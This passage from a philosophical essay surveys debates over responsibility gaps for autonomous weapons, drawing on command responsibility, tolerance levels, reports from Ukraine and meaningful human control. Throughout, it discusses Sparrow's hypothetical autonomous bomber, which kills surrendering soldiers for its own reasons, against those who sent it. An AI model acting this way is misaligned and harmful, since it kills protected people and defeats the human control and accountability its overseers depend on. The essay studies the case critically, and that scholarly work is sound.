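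Schieman could reply that a tool has no share of responsibility to pass on. He discusses Captor, a US Navy mine of the 1970s that lay under water and launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. The mine could make mistakes, and the commanders who decided where and when to lay it were responsible for its use. Sparrow would agree about Captor, because it had no ends of its own. For more sophisticated machines, Schieman draws on how the law treats teenagers, allowing them to do some adult things but not others. He wants commanders to be conservative in estimating what a machine can be trusted with and to guard against the worst outcomes. The US Navy already treats its Aegis air-defence system this way, generally reserving the fully autonomous mode for last-ditch defence at close range.

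This is sensible advice, but an officer who had followed it and still saw her weapon bomb the column would have a strong excuse. Sparrow objects that blaming her would be unfair. Schieman responds "so much the worse for fairness", arguing that only commanders can make sure that violence stays within the rules. Armies may well need to be that strict, but Sparrow was asking whom it would be *just* to hold responsible, so Schieman's response concedes the point in dispute.

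### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) accept that neither the programmers nor the machine can be justly blamed for what a truly autonomous robot does. They propose to make the burden fair through consent. A president or general would sign a "blank check", agreeing beforehand to take the blame, punishment and praise for whatever the robots do. She needs no other causal link to a particular killing. She accepts this responsibility in return for the prestige of her office, much as a ship's captain accepts responsibility for her officers when she takes command. If nobody will sign, they argue, the army should not deploy the robots.

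If an officer had agreed in advance to take responsibility for the weapon's actions, everyone would know whom to punish after it bombed the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example. Her consent partly answers his worry that blaming officers is unfair, and the agreement would also give her a strong motive to check the weapon before using it.

Still, consenting to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. If a woman promises to pay her brother's speeding fines, she owes the money even though she wasn't the one speeding. Oimann classes the blank check with other practical arrangements that settle who bears the burden of a harm, and doubts that they can satisfy victims' resentment. Champagne and Tonkens themselves compare their proposal to scapegoating with the arbitrariness removed. Relatives who wanted to blame the person who wronged the dead men would instead be given someone who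 had agreed to take the blame.

### Command responsibility in law and in practice

The legal doctrine of command responsibility is a less sweeping way to hold senior officers responsible. It makes superiors answer for crimes by their subordinates if they failed to prevent or punish them. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Schieman quotes, the doctrine applies to superiors who knew of a breach, or had information that should have led them to conclude that one was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures against it.

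Command responsibility fits machines badly in two ways. The doctrine presupposes a subordinate's crime, and some lawyers whom Oimann surveys argue that a weapon cannot commit one because it does not act consciously. It also requires that the superior had enough control, which courts judge by whether she had the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. An officer may be able to restrict or recall a weapon but cannot punish it. In a separate article, *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* (2023), Oimann examines whether the control requirement rules the doctrine out for autonomous weapons. Oimann and Salatino (2024), in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, conclude that the doctrine's theoretical basis appears robust and that the significant concerns about putting it into practice should not alone exclude it. They want ethicists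 to draw on more empirical evidence.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, analyse systems deployed in Gaza and support applying the doctrine of command responsibility to commanders who use AI to select targets. Their proposal concerns systems under human control, where a court has more human decisions to examine than it would after the bombing in Sparrow's example. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, traces errors to linked mistakes by people and machines, and treats accountability as a problem for the whole system. This approach may help investigators discover what went wrong, but a series of innocent mistakes is not a war crime. Even if a court treated the autonomous bomber as a subordinate, a commander who had no sign of danger would have a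 good defence.

Armies may also fail to enforce the rules they have. *A Moral Bind?* (2023) argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to commanders' incentives, which often discourage them from holding their own people to account. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody, although people had made every decision. If accountability did work, the article warns, officers might refuse to deploy a weapon that would save lives because they would be blamed if it failed.

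This evidence most weakens the blank check proposal, which depends on the army actually punishing the person who signed. It weakens Himmelreich's argument less, because officers can be responsible for a risk whether or not anyone holds them accountable.

In *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, Wood (2024) says philosophers make the problem look harder than it is. He argues that in almost all cases, one or more people are plainly responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. This is most plausible when a commander sets tight limits before launch. If she restricts a weapon to attacking tanks in a small area for one hour, she can foresee most of what it might do, and it should have no occasion to attack soldiers who have surrendered on foot. But Wood's claim goes too far if she has taken proper care and the weapon does something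 no one could have expected. A commander who sends a trustworthy soldier on a lawful patrol is not guilty of a murder he commits there, so Wood needs a reason to treat the robot differently. The reason would have to be that the robot is only a tool, which Sparrow denies of his imagined bomber.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, also defends the chain of command. Artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons had already distanced those who use force from those who suffer it, and Filler thinks AI speeds up this trend without changing the moral structure that governs war. If an accountability gap opens, Filler blames institutional choices, not the technology. The Kabul strike fits this view, since the Pentagon could have chosen to discipline someone. But if everyone involved in bombing the surrendering soldiers had acted with proper care, no later decision by the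 army could make any of those people culpable.

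## Whether some killings may leave no one to blame

When a freak flood destroys a well-built bridge, people can mourn the dead without looking for a culprit. Simpson and Müller think that some killings by robots could be like this. They deny that killer robots would create Sparrow's gap, because they hold that whoever sends out a nearly autonomous weapon is responsible for its unjust killings. But they accept a second gap, which ordinary machines also create, and argue that a just army can tolerate it.

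### The bridge and the malaria drug

Simpson and Müller use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable an engineered system must be. A bridge might have to carry vehicles of up to five tons for 100 years, in temperatures from −20 to +50 °C. Setting the level is partly a moral decision, because someone has to weigh the cost of a stronger bridge against the harm a collapse would do, and consider who would suffer it.

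Suppose a bridge collapses and kills people. If an overweight seven-ton truck caused the collapse, the driver is responsible. If the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably so is the official who inspected the work. But if the bridge was sound and collapsed in rain so heavy that it falls once in 300 years, the deaths are nobody's fault, because a bridge strong enough to survive it would have taken money better spent elsewhere.

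For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product is reliable enough. The malaria drug Mefloquine can cause hallucinations, and Simpson and Müller imagine a standard under which no more than one patient in 1,000 should have them. To tell whether the drug meets this standard, regulators have to look at everyone who took it, not just one man who hallucinated, and at how well it protected them from malaria. If the drug meets the standard, its maker may owe the man compensation but is not to blame. Simpson and Müller argue that nobody can be blamed for failing to do what they were not required to do, and that morality requires only the reliability set by the tolerance level.

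Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for a military robot among several parties. Public authorities must set the standard and license only weapons that meet it, engineers must build to it, and commanders must use the weapon within its specified limits. Anyone who fails in these duties is to blame for the unjust killings that result. But suppose the right standard allows a robot that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants, and everyone does their job. Then no one is to blame when the robot kills a civilian. Simpson and Müller still think the civilian had a right not to be attacked. They compare the case to diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, which overrides the one worker's right but may be permissible.

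This second gap concerns malfunctions by machines that pursue goals fixed by their programmers. It covers a robot that mistakes an ambulance for a tank, but not Sparrow's bomber, which knows the soldiers are surrendering and kills them for its own reasons. For the bomber, Simpson and Müller must still rely on their claim that the people who deploy it are negligent.

### Sharing out a risk among 20 million people

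One could object that a weapon's tolerance level should be strict, meaning that no failure is acceptable and someone is to blame for each one. People who cross a bridge choose to use it and benefit from it, but enemy civilians have not agreed to face killer robots, and it seems unfair to endanger them to keep the other side's soldiers safe. Simpson and Müller imagine the world of *The Wind in the Willows* with cars that only toads own. The rats and moles, who always walk, gain nothing from the cars, so someone, usually a toad, is to blame whenever a car hits one of them.

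To answer the objection, Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die if nobody acts. Lenman compares policies E and F, and they add G and H.

| Policy | Each person's risk of dying | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
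| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves nine more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would be if nobody acted. Those people can complain that others are made safer by putting them at greater risk. F violates Lenman's requirement that anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions for the sake of each person affected and be able to justify the risk to each of them.

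Policy G passes the test because it makes everyone safer than before, and the people who still face some risk are exactly as safe as they would be under E. H is fairer than G because it results in the same number of deaths but shares the risk equally, and Simpson and Müller agree that a government should choose H if it can.

They think robots are like G. The attacking country's soldiers correspond to the people whose risk disappears, and the enemy's civilians to those whose risk only falls. No policy like H is available, because robots can replace soldiers but not the civilians who live where the fighting is. If an army gave up the robots for the sake of equality, it would put its own soldiers back in danger and leave the civilians worse off too.

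This reasoning depends on the robots actually making civilians safer, so Simpson and Müller set two conditions:

1. The robots must pose less risk to enemy civilians than an all-human force would.
2. That risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

They regard both conditions as necessary but do not claim that they are sufficient to justify using the weapons. In particular, they accept that robots might make governments too willing to go to war. This worry also affects the comparison with G. Suppose robots kill half as many civilians per attack, but the army attacks three times as often because it no longer risks its own soldiers. Civilian deaths would then rise by half, and the civilians would be in the position of the unlucky million under F.

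### Custom, respect and regulation

Sparrow claims that killing in war must show respect for the enemy, and a low risk to civilians does not answer that claim. Simpson and Müller reply that respect is partly a matter of custom. They cite Nagel, whom Sparrow himself relies on, and who remarked that a punch in the mouth is an insult as well as an injury "in our culture". Artillery kills at a distance, but few people now think it more disrespectful than fighting face to face. Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to robots too, as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines.

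They may be right about how people will come to feel. But people can get used to things that are wrong, so a change in feeling would not show that the objection was mistaken. And if respect depends on custom, a society could use a ban to preserve the custom that only people decide whom to kill.

Simpson and Müller sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban." Governments would have to test and license the weapons, and international organisations would hold badly governed states to account. The law could also be stricter than morality and make someone liable for every failure, which would give armies more reason to prevent failures, even those for which nobody was to blame.

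The standard would be difficult to express as a single number. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* points out that a rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine looks after it. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source, works exactly as designed when it destroys a civilian transmitter. The people who fired it where there were civilian transmitters made the mistake. A tolerance level can include conditions of use, just as the bridge's level includes loads and temperatures, but a useful licence would have to specify where and by whom a weapon may be used.

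### What has happened in Ukraine

In 2015, Simpson and Müller thought their conditions would be easiest to meet where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as under water or in nearly uninhabited regions. They also thought it feasible that, within a decade, robots would accurately distinguish armoured vehicles and artillery from unarmoured vehicles by their heat and shape. They suggested that robots patrolling the border in eastern Ukraine could then stop Russian armour.

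By June 2025, this had not quite happened. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine vision could lock on to a moving target but not independently distinguish targets. The Kyiv Independent describes drones whose pilots still have to select the target, so these are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard says that what exists is "task-level autonomy", such as automatic tracking and guidance in the last part of the flight.

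In 2026, The Strategist, an Australian defence publication, reported that Ukraine was giving ground robots AI that identifies enemy soldiers and equipment more accurately and from farther away. According to *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and the ministry wants every front-line drone to have these technologies. The count of 70 includes drones that only follow a target a pilot has picked, so it doesn't show how many systems choose their own targets.

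The most specific allegation of full autonomy concerns Russia. On 6 July 2026, a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. In his 2026 interview with Jacobin, Sparrow was unconvinced that this drone was fully autonomous, because a person had chosen where to send it. But if the investigators are right, at least one army has begun to let AI make the choice that Simpson and Müller had in mind, and to do so near civilians.

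None of these reports compares the risk to civilians from autonomous weapons with the risk from human forces on similar missions, and there appears to be no public data on this. A fair comparison would need the number of attacks as well as the number of deaths, and armies at war have little reason to publish either. So nobody can yet show that the first condition holds in Ukraine. Armies may not wait for that evidence, and McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will lead them to abandon human targeting completely.

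### Fatalists and deflationists

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think both sides of this debate view the problem too narrowly. They class Sparrow with Matthias as a "fatalist", someone who treats the responsibility gap as new and intractable. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, and think fatalists consider only one of them, culpability, and attribute the gap to machines that learn. But large bureaucracies and companies made it hard to find a culprit long before AI, because so many people contributed to each decision.

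This criticism is more effective against Matthias than against Sparrow. Sparrow worries about a machine deciding to kill, and this worry would remain even if only one officer and one programmer were involved. He also doesn't think the gap is unavoidable, since an army can refuse to use the weapons.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Simpson and Müller "deflationists" because they treat the gap as neither new nor a serious problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are unavoidable and acceptable, but they think the comparison with bridges comes close to assuming what is in dispute. People broadly agree on what a careful bridge builder does, while lawyers are still debating what counts as reasonable care with AI, partly because a system can behave in ways its makers did not foresee and partly because so many people influence it.

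They also worry about who would set the standard. If the risk only has to be as low as technology allows, the decision may fall to engineers, who could honestly believe they had done enough when the public would disagree. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to medical negligence cases, in which courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions about acceptable practice.

Simpson and Müller answer the second criticism well. They assign regulation to public authorities, and their first condition would rule out a robot that endangered civilians more than soldiers do, even if engineers could not make it any safer. The first criticism is harder to answer. Before anyone can call a killing a permissible malfunction, someone has to decide how much testing was enough and which failures the makers should have looked for. If the authorities set a lax standard, an army could describe a careless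 killing as blameless.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own remedy is to design for "meaningful human control", following an account that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. Such control applies to the whole system, including the people and organisations around the machine, and does not require a person to steer the weapon or approve each shot. Its two conditions are called tracking and tracing.

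A drone patrolling a border might attack armoured vehicles without waiting for human approval. Tracking requires the whole system to respond to the relevant facts around it and to the relevant human reasons, including the commander's plan and the legal ban on attacking soldiers who have surrendered. If a tank crew climbs out and raises a white flag, something in the system has to stop the attack. That could be an observer who is watching and can call the drone off in time, in which case the drone's software doesn't need to recognise surrender.

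Tracing requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the drone understands what it can and cannot do. This person must also know that she may have to answer for what it does, and be able to fulfil that responsibility. Suppose the engineers know that the drone mistakes tractors for tanks in fog but have no say over when it flies. The officer who launches it has a say, but nobody has told her about this flaw. If the drone kills a farmer, the engineers and the officer may each have an excuse. To satisfy tracing, the army would have to train the officer and give her the power to refuse a launch. If she then launched the drone in fog, she would clearly be to blame.

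This would prevent many gaps before anyone died, but not all. The officer might launch the drone on a clear day, fully understanding its known faults, and it might still kill a farmer because of a fault nobody had discovered. She would owe people an explanation, but it would be hard to blame her. In cases like this, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's position is close to Simpson and Müller's.

They also doubt that many autonomous weapons could meet the conditions. In a note, they allow that a self-driving car could remain under meaningful human control without supervision if it had its own lane and signs it could read. But they think control may fail in places where the morally important features are too hard for a machine to interpret, such as "present-day battlefields". They have the same doubt about learning systems that can reprogram themselves in ways that no longer reflect human reasons.

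Sparrow's bomber would fail the tracking condition because it acts on its own reasons, against those of the people who sent it. Requiring meaningful human control therefore rules out using the bomber, as Sparrow also concludes, but does not identify anyone to blame for the bombing. For simpler weapons, the requirement offers a way to keep someone answerable, but armies would have to limit the weapons' independence, which is part of what makes them useful. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls it paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then limit them to meet requirements for human control, and proposes replacing the idea with "meaningful human command". This is a reasonable point about military usefulness, but it does not make it fairer to blame an officer for a decision she did not control.

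### Replacing the concept, or accepting the gap

Some philosophers want to change the concept of a responsibility gap rather than look for ways to close such gaps. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones: an "epistemic responsibility gap", which is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a "control misalignment", which is a failure to distribute control in the right way.

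The second idea resembles the "control gap" that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) describe in *Artificial agents*. A control gap exists when a machine can bring about an outcome but lacks the moral control that it ought to have or at least imitate. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that responsibility gaps exist. They think a harm is either an accident or indirectly the fault of someone who could have prevented it earlier.

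If an engineer had secretly disabled the bomber's safeguards and the records had burned, there would be an epistemic gap, because someone would be to blame but investigators could not find out who. In Sparrow's case, he thinks no one would be to blame even if investigators knew everything. "Control misalignment" describes his bomber better, because the bomber can kill prisoners and nothing ensures that it will spare them. The concept is also more practical, because inspectors could look for the misalignment before the bomber flew.

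But the new terms do not settle the dispute with Sparrow. If everyone involved took proper care, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would presumably have to call the bombing an accident. That is plausible if the bomber is only a complicated device, but much less so if it really decided to kill the prisoners, as Sparrow supposes.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that a responsibility gap need not be a problem even if it exists. It also argues that gaps are rarer than Sparrow thinks, because people can be responsible for things they do not control. For example, a driver who knows he has epilepsy is responsible if he has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist, because he knowingly took that risk. The chapter accepts that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

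The chapter then considers two reasons for holding people responsible. The first is to prevent the harm from happening again, but the chapter argues that a programmer may be able to do this by correcting the software, without anyone being punished. This is a good reply in the cases at issue here, where everyone took proper care, because nobody's bad conduct needs deterring and fixing the machine may be enough to prevent further harm.

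The second reason is to affirm the victim's dignity. The chapter argues that people can do this in other ways, such as holding a funeral. This argument is less convincing, because a funeral honours someone who died of an illness just as much as someone who was killed unjustly. An apology and compensation from the state that sent the bomber would do more to acknowledge the wrong, and a state can offer both without finding a culprit. They would still come too late to satisfy Sparrow, who thinks respect for an enemy requires someone to take responsibility for the decision to kill him.
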